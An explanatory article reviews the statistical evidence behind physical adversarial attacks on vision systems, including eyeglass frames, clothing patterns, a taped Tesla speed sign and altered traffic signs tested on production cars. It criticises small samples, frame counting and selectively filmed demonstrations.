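Albert and colleagues also criticize who was tested. When a paper didn't describe its participants, they wrote to its authors and learned that researchers had often tested on themselves or on colleagues. These convenience samples, made up of whoever was available, tend to leave out people unlike the researchers. In the clothing tests, height and weight also rarely varied. Albert and colleagues call for participants of different genders, races, body shapes and abilities, especially from heavily surveilled groups.

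A varied sample of ten or twenty people would still provide little evidence of how well an attack works for any one group, because each group would have only a few members. But the variety can expose an unexpected failure.

### Eyeglass frames on three authors

Schneier (2016), in *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems*, wrote that "you can fool facial recognition systems" with printed glasses. He was introducing a conference paper by Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter, in which the first three authors wore the glasses. The audit covers a 2019 journal article by the same team, in which the same three people wore them.

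For the 2016 test, the team trained one model to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143, with the three wearers in both groups. Software computed a separate pattern for each wearer, model and goal, which the team printed and fixed to real frames. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and moved their heads slightly while a camera took 30 to 50 pictures per session. A picture counted as a success for "dodging" if the model identified the wearer as anyone else, and for "impersonation" if it identified the wearer as one particular target. Without the glasses, both models recognised all three people in every picture.

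In software, dodging with glasses succeeded every time and impersonation succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts. In the physical test, the dodging rate was 100% for four of the six combinations of wearer and model, 97% for one and 80% for the other. Impersonation rates ranged from 16% to 100%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but it lists each wearer's results separately.

The 80% result came from the first author's second attempt. The smaller model had recognised him in every picture when he wore normal-sized frames, so the team made larger ones that covered 10% of the image instead of 6%. They suspected that the model had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person in its training pictures who wore them. If the third author had been the only tester, the paper would have reported 100% success against both models, whereas the first author testing alone would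 have started with a complete failure.

The 2019 article also reports its retries. When an impersonation failed, the team picked another random target, and the table gives the number of targets tried for each result. The team tried 22 targets to get the twelve published results. In those twelve, the model named the target in 68% of frames on average. Counting the ten abandoned targets as zero would lower the average to 37%.

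### A patch and two kinds of shirt

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a pattern about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of their body. In the digital test, software pasted it onto photographs of pedestrians. The patch hid 73.5% of the people that the detector YOLOv2 had found in the original photographs. A patch of random noise hid 12.9%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

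The physical test consists of still frames and a demonstration video. Thys and colleagues give no number of people or frames and no success rate, and write that the patch "seems to work quite well" if the person holds it in the right position. They conclude cautiously that similar security systems "might be vulnerable", and predict that a future T-shirt could make its wearer "virtually invisible" to cameras using this detector. The Verge's headline then used nearly the same words for the existing patch, which it said "makes you pretty much invisible to AI".

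In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues filmed two or three people walking, one of them in a shirt designed to evade person detectors. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where the detector was failing anyway. Detection accuracy on ordinary clothes was over 97%. Against YOLOv2, the shirt succeeded in 74% of frames in the digital test and 57% in the physical one.

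The physical test set has 24 videos and 928 frames. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 57% and doesn't report how many videos show each shirt. If the frames were independent and all showed this shirt, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The team compared three methods against two detectors, which makes six patterns, and filmed six videos at each of four locations. They may have filmed each pattern once per location, in which case the 57% would come from four videos.

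The audit lists five people for this paper, but those five took part in later tests of posture and busy scenes. Xu and colleagues do not say how many people wore the shirt in the videos used to calculate the 57% rate. They report a rate of 59% for new people in new places, compared with 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. Because the people and places changed together, the effect of a new wearer remains unknown. For the five later participants, the paper gives only averages, such as 32% when sitting and 63% when running in place.

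The physical results are also weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a drop of around 10% from the digital rate in every setting, but outdoors the rate fell from 74% to 47%. VentureBeat's headline that researchers had foiled a detector with a T-shirt was fair, because it reported only that this had happened.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, printed eight patterns on clothing and photographed one person wearing them at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. They took 40 photographs per pattern and 40 without a pattern, for a total of 360. A photograph counted as a success if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of them. The best patterns succeeded about 50% of the time against YOLOv2 and did worse against other detectors. If 20 of 40 photographs were successes,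 treating them as independent gives an exact confidence interval of 33.8% to 66.2%, which would apply only to this one wearer.

The team measured its digital tests by average precision, a score that combines missed people and false alarms across all confidence thresholds. The strongest pattern lowered YOLOv2's score from 63.6 to 10.7, whereas a plain grey patch lowered it only to 48.0. In a separate test with 630 photographs of posters, the controls included the adversarial pattern held upside down. The upside-down pattern had the same size and colours but performed poorly, which is good evidence that the pattern itself matters.

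Wu and colleagues conclude that digital attacks can carry over to the real world, though less reliably than attacks on simple classifiers. Readers of the paper's title or the New Yorker would have expected a stronger result. Albert and colleagues say Wu's group explained its method better than most, but they object to the group's public claims, citing a page named "invisibilitycloak" at an online print shop.

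| Artefact | Wearers | Physical images | Digital result | Physical result | Interval for the physical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames (2016) | 3 | 30–50 pictures per session | 92–100% | 80–100% dodging, 16–100% impersonation | No |
| Hand-held patch | Not stated | Footage, no count | 73.5% | No rate | No |
| T-shirt | Not stated for the main test | 928 frames from 24 videos | 74% | 57% | No |
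| Printed clothing | 1 | 40 photographs per pattern | Average precision from 63.6 to 10.7 | About 50% | No |

### Why people are the unit

The 2019 eyeglass article shows how much an average can depend on one wearer. The team compared a new way of computing the glasses with its 2016 method, using the same three people, four models and about 75 video frames per attempt. The average dodging rate was 67% for the old method and 97% for the new one. The published results allow a breakdown by person:

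| Wearer | 2016 method | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 9.0% | 94.8% |
| Second author | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| Third author | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The old method worked nearly every time on two people and hardly ever on the third, so its 67% average isn't close to the result for any of them. More than 90% of the new method's advantage comes from one man.

The article reports a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03), meaning that a gap this large would arise 3% of the time if the methods were equally good. That calculation treats the twelve combinations of wearer and model as independent, although each person appears in four of them. Averaging each person's results first leaves three differences, and the same test then gives p = 0.38. The new method clearly helped the first author, but three people are too few to establish how much it would help others.

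Filming more frames of the same few people can't show how well an attack works on others. Suppose one team films a single person wearing an adversarial shirt, and a detector misses the wearer in 600 of 1,000 frames. Another team films 50 wearers for 20 frames each and also counts 600 misses. Both teams would report a 60% success rate, and a calculation that treats frames as independent would give both a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%.

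The single-wearer result supports a claim about that wearer, provided that the frames come from enough separate recordings. It might also show in detail how distance and angle affect the shirt's performance. But it is only one observation for a claim about people in general, and it doesn't show how much people vary. If individual success rates typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, a wearer at 60% would be unremarkable whether the average were 40% or 80%.

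With 50 wearers, the team can measure the variation between them. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error of the average is 25/√50, or about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. This interval is wider than the frame-level one, but it applies to new people as long as they resemble the 50, which would be doubtful if all 50 came from one laboratory.

The individual results also show how the 60% is spread across wearers. The detector might miss each wearer in 12 of 20 frames, or it might miss 30 wearers in every frame and always find the other 20. In the second case, the shirt hides 60% of people completely, with an exact interval of 45.2% to 73.6%, and does nothing for the rest. Somebody deciding whether to rely on the shirt would want to know which group they were in, and they can't learn that from the total of 600 missed frames.

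A study too small to estimate an average can still show that results differ between people. If an attack fails completely on one person in five, a test on one randomly chosen wearer has an 80% chance of missing this. The chance falls to 51% with three wearers, 33% with five, 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. A team may therefore learn more by testing ten wearers instead of one than by recording 10,000 frames instead of 1,000.

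### Reasons to test on so few

Researchers can have good reasons for using small samples. *Invisible Mask* cites the possible medical risks of infrared light as the reason for not recruiting many volunteers. Researchers who test a device on themselves know what it does, and they don't have to collect and store images of other people's faces.

Testing each person can also take considerable work. Printing a pair of the 2016 glasses cost about 22 cents, but each participant had to supply around 40 photographs to train the models and attend five sessions, and computing one pattern could take over four hours on a laptop. A shirt is easier for participants to share, although it won't fit everyone.

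A paper may claim only that its method works on its authors. The 2016 sample is adequate to show that those particular glasses fooled those two models when those three people wore them indoors. Albert and colleagues don't dispute such claims, and they say they are not judging the digital results. They object to treating such narrow findings as evidence that an attack is "practical" or works in the "real world", terms that several of the papers use to describe their own work.

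Generalizing from a few test subjects to other people probably matters most when someone's safety depends on the result. A company can fix a weakness after seeing it exploited once, but a protester in an adversarial shirt needs it to work on their own body, from every camera they pass. A test on one researcher offers very little assurance of that.

### Samples in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have slightly more participants. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested a forehead patch on ten people who walked towards a camera, and scored it by frame. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) had five volunteers, three women and two men, hold a phone showing an adversarial pattern near the lower part of their face. Each volunteer got five personal patterns per method, so the result doesn't depend on a single pattern, but the extra patterns don't increase the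 number of people tested.

Clothing studies have changed less. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports all its physical results as averages over its two wearers, which hides any difference between them. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) used five volunteers, who appeared in groups of two to four in 116 videos. The team took one pair of visible and thermal images per second, 5,220 in all, which reduces duplication between neighbouring frames. It also filmed people in ordinary clothes and in clothes with a random pattern. This is a far better test than most earlier ones, but it still used only five wearers.

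*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a study of patterns applied to the face, comes closest to following the audit's recommendations. Its 20 participants were of African, European, South Asian and East Asian descent, and those who normally wore glasses took part with and without them. The paper reports an average glasses effect of 1.88 percentage points, shows the distribution of similarity scores for each pattern, and acknowledges that the patterns often moved a score towards the threshold without causing an error. It is less careful in reporting that "multiple participants" couldn't unlock their phones with the patterns on, because it doesn't say how many tried.

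These five studies had 10, 5, 2, 5 and 20 participants, a median of five. The median of the six known numbers in the audit is four. Neither set is a random sample of the field, but together they show little sign of a general move to larger groups. In the recent *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, the section on what evaluations should report covers persistence over time, sensors, cameras, distance and the realism of the artefact, but not the number of wearers.

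Ethical review is evidently feasible in this kind of work. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026), a study of what reflections on a face reveal during video calls, reports review board approval, informed consent and encrypted storage, and shows only its authors' faces.

Other studies use no live participants. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) used faces from a public dataset, shown on a laptop screen and photographed again. This method keeps expression and pose the same in every condition, lets other laboratories repeat the test, and can cover many more faces than a team could recruit.

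*Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies a 19th-century illusion to face recognition, also tests photographs of faces on a screen instead of people. It goes further by concluding that identical experiments with people would not change its main findings. Its evidence is that the recognition models still matched the rephotographed faces well and that spoof detectors rarely rejected them. This baseline shows that the screen didn't break the systems, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work with people who move, blink and turn their heads.

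## A speed-limit sign, a strip of tape and a demonstration video

In February 2020, the security company McAfee released a short video of a Tesla accelerating after its camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Researchers had stuck a strip of black tape on the sign. Earlier stop-sign stickers and adversarial shirts had fooled models on researchers' computers, but this attack changed what a production car did. The video shows one success, while in McAfee's tests of the tape on one car, the camera read 85 in 25 of 43 attempts.

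### From four stickers to one strip

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a blog post by Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, describes 18 months of work. The team began by repeating published attacks, including the one by Evtimov and colleagues, using its own sign classifier and a webcam. Its stickers made the classifier read a stop sign as "added lane", but the team then switched to speed limit signs because cars did not yet act on stop signs. The team also blocked parts of a sign and put stickers in random places, and the classifier still read the sign correctly.

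The team next attacked a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose cameras used the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, an Intel-owned supplier. Four stickers designed in the lab made the camera read 35 as 85 "almost immediately". The team then removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. It still worked with about two inches of tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

McAfee took this as evidence that attacks developed on an open model carry over to a closed one with similar features. The post describes no test of randomly placed stickers on the Tesla, so it doesn't show whether the computed positions mattered there. The single strip is even weaker evidence, since a person can see without a neural network that a longer middle bar makes a 3 look more like an 8.

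So far, the camera had only put a wrong number on the car's display. The team learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes that the cruise control could adopt the displayed limit as its target speed. Mark Bereza, a McAfee colleague, owned a Tesla with the right features, and the team tested this on his car.

Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, describes a clip in which the car rolls along slowly, "85" appears on the display, the driver switches on the cruise control and the car speeds up. The driver brakes at about 50 mph. The driver has to double-tap a lever after the camera has read the sign, and Povolny couldn't explain why the order mattered. According to Ratchet+Wrench, he told the news site Recode that the system was completely proprietary.

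Accounts differ on which car accelerated. Stumpf wrote that it was a Model S, and The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) described a Model X. McAfee reported misreadings on both cars, but its post identifies the one in the acceleration test only as Bereza's Tesla.

### 25 of 43

The blog post contains no trial counts but links to a separate test matrix, from which The Register took the main figures. Over four days, the team ran 125 tests on a Model X with various styles of sticker. Of these, 43 used the strip of tape, and the camera read the sign as 85 in 25 of those 43 tests (58%).

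If the 43 tests were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 42.1% to 73.0%. But they all used one car over four days, so the real uncertainty is larger. The Register gives no results for the other 82 tests, and neither account reports how often the car misread the sign without tape.

A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that the misreading was "not quite 100 per cent reliable" while the car was moving, which most people would take to mean that it failed occasionally. The tape failed in 18 of 43 tests, a success rate of 58%. The Register doesn't separate moving tests from stationary ones, but the success rate in motion would have to be far above 58% to fit the spokesperson's description.

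The spokesperson also said that, after a misreading, the cruise control set the wrong target speed 100% of the time. Neither the post nor The Register gives the number of attempts. The claim is still easy to believe, because Tesla's release notes describe a function that sets the cruise control to the displayed limit, so a misread limit would become the target speed.

There is even less evidence about newer hardware. McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to be susceptible, but called this testing "very limited". The post doesn't give the number of attempts. Three failures in three attempts would be mild evidence of an improvement, since the old camera would produce the same result only about 7% of the time. They would still be consistent with a success rate as high as 63.2%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound.

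### Replies and headlines

Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool human drivers. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, the company added that it had designed the system to support drivers, and that autonomous cars would also use other data such as maps. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* disagreed about the sign, insisting that no sober, sighted person would misread it. Neither Mobileye nor Jalopnik cited a test, though showing the sign briefly to a few dozen drivers would have largely settled the question.

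Tesla did not answer reporters' requests for comment. McAfee wrote that both companies had shown interest but had announced no plans to fix the existing hardware. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that Tesla had acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware.

The 50 mph in that headline is the difference between 35 and 85. The car in the video gained almost that much speed, but only because it started from a slow roll, and it never got near 85. MIT Technology Review also wrote that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which McAfee's post doesn't support. Fox Business' *Tesla Model S tricked into accelerating 50 mph by security researchers* used the same number. The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020) is closer to what happened because it uses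 "some" and the past tense.

In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Beene (2020) reported several limits of the test, including the sequence of steps it required. Beene, CBS News, MIT Technology Review, Stumpf and Jalopnik all left out the success rate, although Jalopnik pointed readers to the test matrix. The Register had an excitable headline but the best numbers, and its counts put the score at 25 to 18.

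Press accounts can also overstate reassuring results. McAfee's limited test covered one 2020 vehicle, but MIT Technology Review reported that "several new versions" of the camera had resisted the attack in preliminary testing.

### Keen Lab's stickers on the road

A year earlier, Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) had reported that stickers on the road could send a Tesla into the wrong lane. The lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so it could feed in altered images and read the network's output directly.

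The full technical report, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, describes two attacks on lane recognition. The team first tried to make a real lane line disappear. Large changes to the camera image worked, but smaller ones had almost no effect. Patches stuck around a real line removed it from the car's display, but the team judged them too conspicuous and concluded that the system recognised lanes robustly. The team was right to include this result, because it lets readers see which approach was abandoned.

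Keen Lab then tried to make the network detect a lane that wasn't there. Adding three tiny squares to a camera image was enough for it to do so with high confidence. The team pasted small stickers on the ground at an intersection and let the car cross under Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping feature. Autosteer treated the stickers as a continuation of the car's lane line and steered it into the oncoming lane.

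The report describes one intersection and does not give the number of crossings or how often the car stayed in its own lane, so the result is less informative about reliability than McAfee's 25 of 43.

In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published in full, Tesla called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Tesla disputed only the danger and did not deny that the car had followed the stickers. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes a further statement in which Tesla praised the skill behind the report but said it didn't qualify for its bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "solid work by Keen, as usual", according to The Register (2019). He may have been praising other parts of the report, such as steering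 the car with a gamepad.

By the time of the McAfee video, CBS News and MIT Technology Review were both saying that Keen Lab's car had entered the wrong lane "in traffic", though the technical report mentions no other vehicles in the test. Both also wrote that the 2017 stop-sign stickers had fooled a self-driving car, but Evtimov and colleagues had tested only classifiers. Beene correctly wrote that the stickers had tricked a computer vision system.

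### How a rare success becomes a typical-looking video

A team that wants a video of its attack can simply keep trying until it gets one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works one time in ten will produce at least one usable clip in 20 attempts with a probability of 88%.

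| True success rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

No one has to be dishonest for this to happen. A team naturally stops filming when the attack works, and naturally publishes that take.

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether an attack works 10% or 90% of the time. If the team made only one attempt and would have published any result, a success is useful evidence because it is nine times as likely at the higher rate. If the team was willing to try up to 20 times, it would get a successful clip 88% of the time at the lower rate and practically always at the higher one. The same footage may then hardly help the viewer decide, because a successful clip is only about 1.14 times as likely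 at the higher rate.

McAfee's video probably didn't need much selection. At a 58% success rate, a team would get its first misreading in fewer than two attempts on average, and within three attempts 93% of the time. But viewers need the trial counts to work this out, because the video would look the same if the tape had worked once in 20 attempts.

A still picture is even easier to select. If a detector missed its target in 1% of frames independently, a ten-second video of 300 frames would contain at least one miss 95% of the time. Neighbouring frames in real video resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but distance and light change during a drive, so a drive in which the attack mostly fails can easily contain a few frames where it works. In the earlier hypothetical shirt test, even the third wearer, whom the detector usually found, would provide 30 convincing photographs to choose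 from.

Choosing the camera position causes a different problem, because an attack filmed from a favourable position will work repeatedly. The graffiti stickers on the stop sign failed mainly at 5 feet. A team that filmed them only from 15 feet or more could honestly show several takes in a row without a failure, and more takes from the same distances would not reveal the weakness.

Teams also choose among printed artefacts before the recorded test. Suppose a team prints ten stickers that each have a 50% chance of working on any trial, tries each one five times and keeps the best. The chosen sticker will have scored 83% on average in those trials, purely by luck. Publishing that score would overstate the attack's success rate by an average of 33 percentage points. If the team instead runs a fresh test of the chosen sticker and reports every attempt, the expected rate is 50%, so the selection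 does not bias the result.

Some stickers work better than others, so even a fresh test of the best one overstates how well the method works unless the team also reports how many stickers it printed and rejected. McAfee tested various sticker styles and publicised the strip of tape. Because it tested the strip 43 times, luck in choosing it matters much less than it would with five tests, but the 58% result applies to that strip, not to altered signs in general.

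### When one success is enough

Security researchers have a good reason to publish single successes, because one working example proves that a flaw exists and the vendor can start fixing it without knowing how often the attack works. The appendix to *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* contains a script that gave Keen Lab full control of the Autopilot computer, and a success rate for the script would have added little. According to the appendix, Tesla fixed the flaw in a later release.

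An attacker can also try more than once. A sticker on a sign stays there, and every vulnerable car that passes is another attempt. If the sticker fooled 1% of those cars and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 would misread the sign. Repeated attempts can make a success likely even when each one rarely works, so a single clip is poor evidence that an attack is reliable, and a vendor shouldn't dismiss an attack because it is unreliable.

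This argument works well for the claim that the flaw exists. The video and McAfee's account show that the camera could misread a slightly altered 3 as an 8, and that nothing in the car stopped the cruise control from accepting the result. Jalopnik pointed out that nearly all drivers would doubt even a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street. An engineer who saw this happen once could add a check against a map or the previous limit.

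The comparison with ordinary software flaws is limited, because a patch can usually remove a coding error completely. A system that learned to read signs from examples will always misread some, including worn or dirty ones that nobody has attacked. To decide which errors to work on first, a vendor needs to know how often each occurs. For the tape, it would also need to know how often the system misreads the same sign without tape.

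One success is weak evidence of reliability, and it can't show how many cars are vulnerable. McAfee, which had fooled two cars, mentioned that more than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye's camera system, and The Register applied that number to the EyeQ3 specifically. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable setup, and noted that apparently nobody had run the test on other makes with the same chip.

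Claims that the attack is dangerous need the most additional evidence. For the tape to cause a crash, a driver of an affected car would have to double-tap the lever after passing the sign, have no slower vehicle ahead for the cruise control to follow, and fail to brake in time. McAfee's post gives no figures for any of this. CBS News quoted Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety as saying the study demonstrated "how dangerous the feature can be for everyone on the road". He may be right about the feature, but the video shows an attentive driver stopping the acceleration without trouble. McAfee was more restrained. Povolny told Beene it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars were truly autonomous, and the blog post called the work "highly academic".

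### What would make the video informative

An informative video would show a complete, unedited run, from before the sign comes into view until the driver takes over, with the display and the driver's hands visible. Viewers of the McAfee clip would then see that the car accelerates only after the driver switches on the cruise control. An unedited run can still be the best of 20 attempts, so the team also needs to report how many attempts it made after it stopped changing the artefact and the set-up.

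Researchers should also count the failures and film at least one. If the tape failed mainly in glare or at higher speed, an engineer would learn more from the failed runs than from another success. McAfee had already done the hard part by running the tests and publishing the matrix. A caption reading "85 mph in 25 of 43 tests" would have shown every viewer the result, and a failure would have been easy to film, since the tape failed about two times in five.

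## Four production cars tested three times per condition

McAfee and Keen Lab each attacked one manufacturer's cars, so neither could tell whether an attack that fools one brand would fool another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on four production car models. The attacks alter a traffic sign so that a camera system overlooks it. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

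### A rooftop, two signs and 5 mph

The team drove the cars past stop signs and speed limit signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and measured the light during the tests. Someone watched the car's display, and the attack counted as a success if the car passed without showing the correct sign. The team also drove past unaltered signs as a baseline.

Each of the three attacks had two versions, one computed on the detector YOLO v5 and one on Faster R-CNN, making six altered signs of each type. The 30 combinations would then correspond to five pairings of a car with a sign type. Four cars and two sign types could make eight pairings, but production cars differ in which signs they recognise.

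All four models come from leading US brands. Wang and colleagues informed the companies and kept the models anonymous. They even showed conference audiences five possible cars, one of them a decoy. The anonymity protects owners of the vulnerable cars, but it also prevents other laboratories from repeating the test on the same models.

### Rebuilt attacks and a borrowed average

None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the published descriptions. An attack's failure on a car could therefore mean that the car resists the attack, or that the rebuilt version is weaker than the original.

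The later paper *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the same difficulty. The researchers tried to reproduce one of the three attacks and found that its paper left out important settings, including how the images were varied during the computation. They decided they could not compare effectiveness fairly, so they compared only computing time. For another attack, they avoided the problem by using attack images supplied by the original authors.

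The 51.6% is also a flawed benchmark because it averages attacks whose success rates differ too much for one figure to describe any of them well. One is the pair of stickers from Eykholt and colleagues, which scored only 18.9% outdoors against Faster R-CNN. Another comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), in which Jia, Lu and colleagues computed an adversarial speed limit sign on YOLO v5 and tested it on four other detectors. It worked in 71.0% to 97.6% of frames, with an average of 89.8%.

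The third attack comes from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), in which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues also measured success as the share of video frames in which the attack worked. All three original teams therefore filmed their signs, ran the footage through academic detectors and counted frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted drives past a sign. The 51.6% and 6.67% results differ in the target, the unit counted and who made the artefacts, so the gap of 45 percentage points can't be attributed to the cars alone.

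### Intervals for three runs

Wang and colleagues write that they can't compute statistical significance when all three runs of a combination agree. That is true of the t-test and similar methods, which fail on identical results for the same reason the textbook interval does.

The exact interval doesn't have this problem. For three successes in three runs, it goes from 0.025^(1/3), or 29.2%, to 100%. For three failures, it goes from 0% to 70.8%. Both intervals include every rate from 30% to 70%, so if an attack succeeded three times on one car and failed three times on another, the intervals alone wouldn't rule out that it works equally well on both.

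Fisher's exact test formalizes the earlier calculation and can be used to compare altered signs with clean ones. If a car misses the altered sign in all three runs and the clean sign in none, the one-sided p-value is 0.05, because chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. The two-sided test also counts the opposite split, in which the car misses only the clean sign, and gives a p-value of 0.10.

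This is the most extreme result possible with three altered and three clean runs, so no other result could produce a smaller p-value. Under the usual rule that p must be below 0.05, the design could not have shown significance for any single combination, however well the attack worked. With a fourth run of each kind, the smallest possible p-values would have been 0.014 and 0.029, both below the threshold.

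Fisher's test doesn't account for what people already know about cars, though. If a car misses a clean stop sign in one pass out of twenty, it would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 tries, and the chance of this happening in at least one of 30 combinations is about 0.4%. On that assumption, the two perfect scores are good evidence that the altered signs had an effect, even though the p-value can't fall below 0.05.

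### A p-value without a hypothesis

Wang and colleagues report p below 0.02 for the experiment as a whole, but they don't state their null hypothesis, the assumption that a test tries to reject. The p-value has no definite meaning without it.

One hypothesis is that the attacks work as well on cars as in the original papers. If each combination had a 51.6% chance of success, two or fewer successes out of 30 would occur about twice in ten million experiments. A team with a result that extreme would be unlikely to report it as "below 0.02".

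Another possibility is that the altered signs made no difference. Across all combinations, the cars missed the sign in six of 90 runs. If 90 clean runs had produced no misses, Fisher's test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.014. A t-test of whether the average of the 90 results differs from zero gives about 0.013. Either value would fit the published figure, but both tests treat the runs as independent.

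Every combination gave the same result in all three runs, so the runs were clearly not independent. If each run had succeeded independently 6.67% of the time, between five and six of the 30 combinations should have given mixed results, and the chance of none doing so would have been about 0.2%. The intra-cluster correlation, used earlier for video frames, is 1 here, so the 90 runs carry only as much information about the overall rate as 30 independent runs.

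If each of the 30 combinations is counted once, Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.25 for two successes against none, and the t-test gives 0.16. So if the published figure came from such a test, its significance depended on counting each result three times. That wouldn't show that the attacks are harmless. One genuine success refutes the hypothesis that they never succeed, so that hypothesis hardly needs a statistical test.

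The same choice of unit affects the interval around the overall rate:

| What is counted | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6 of 90 (6.7%) | 2.5–13.9% |
| All combinations | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 0.8–22.1% |
| Runs in one successful combination | 3 of 3 (100%) | 29.2–100% |
| Runs in one failed combination | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0–70.8% |

The interval for combinations is nearly twice as wide as the one for runs, but it's still too narrow for a claim about cars in general. Each pairing of car and sign accounts for six of the 30 combinations, one for each version of the attacks, and all 30 came from the same four cars. The sample size for a claim about other car models is therefore four. At most two of those cars were vulnerable to any attack in the test, and the exact interval for two out of four is 6.8% to 93.2%.

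Pooling also hides differences between the cars. The results seem to show a high risk for owners of one or two models and little or none for the rest, whereas an overall rate of 6.67% suggests a small risk that every driver shares equally. Adding a fifth car that resisted every attack would have lowered the pooled rate without making any of the other four safer.

### The case for stopping at three

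Wang and colleagues had practical reasons for making only three runs. Three runs took more than two hours per car. At that pace, ten would take nearly seven hours, and the light on the sign would change as the sun moved, adding a new source of variation to a comparison the team was trying to keep constant.

Their best argument is that the outcomes hardly varied between runs. When a car produces the same result three times in each of 30 combinations, a fourth run under the same conditions will probably produce it again. The team would have learned more by testing another car, a fresh print of the same pattern, or on a cloudy day.

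An earlier experiment found the same consistency. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) placed altered and clean speed limit signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. They drove a production car past the signs for several laps, at speeds from 30 to 70 km/h and in light that changed over several hours. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs did so in almost every lap, so success depended much more on the sign than on the lap.

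That 40% is the share of a heavily selected group. Morgulis and colleagues showed about 1,500 computed signs on a television, photographed them from different angles and ran a classifier on the pictures. They kept roughly 100 that fooled the classifier from over 90% of usable angles, then chose by hand which to print. They describe this selection openly, and it sensibly avoided printing hundreds of signs, but the share among all 1,500 would probably have been far lower.

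Wang and colleagues also defend their three runs by noting that earlier tests on cars were run only once. This fairly describes much of the literature. Jia and colleagues drove one new car past their altered signs and published pictures of its display without reporting how many runs they made. But Morgulis and colleagues had made several laps, and McAfee had tested its strip of tape 43 times.

These tests also define success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when the car did not react to the altered sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the sign was missing from the car's display. An attack that always made signs disappear would score 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

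### Weak transfer between cars, and a 100% from three runs

The finding that the attacks transfer poorly from car to car is well supported. With three runs each, any one of the 28 failed combinations might still work more than half the time, but that can't be true of all of them. Even if each worked in 10% of runs, independently, the chance of all 84 runs failing would be about 0.014%. Most of these attacks must have been weak under the test conditions.

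This evidence is about the group, so three failures don't prove that a particular manufacturer's car is safe. If the runs were independent, an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight, and one or two such attacks could easily have gone unnoticed among the 28 failed combinations. The consistency between runs makes this less likely.

The result also corrects an impression left by Jia and colleagues, whose attack had worked on the one car they tried. Wang and colleagues argue that only a test on several car models could have shown how little that success generalised. For this purpose, testing four cars three times each was much more useful than testing one car twelve times.

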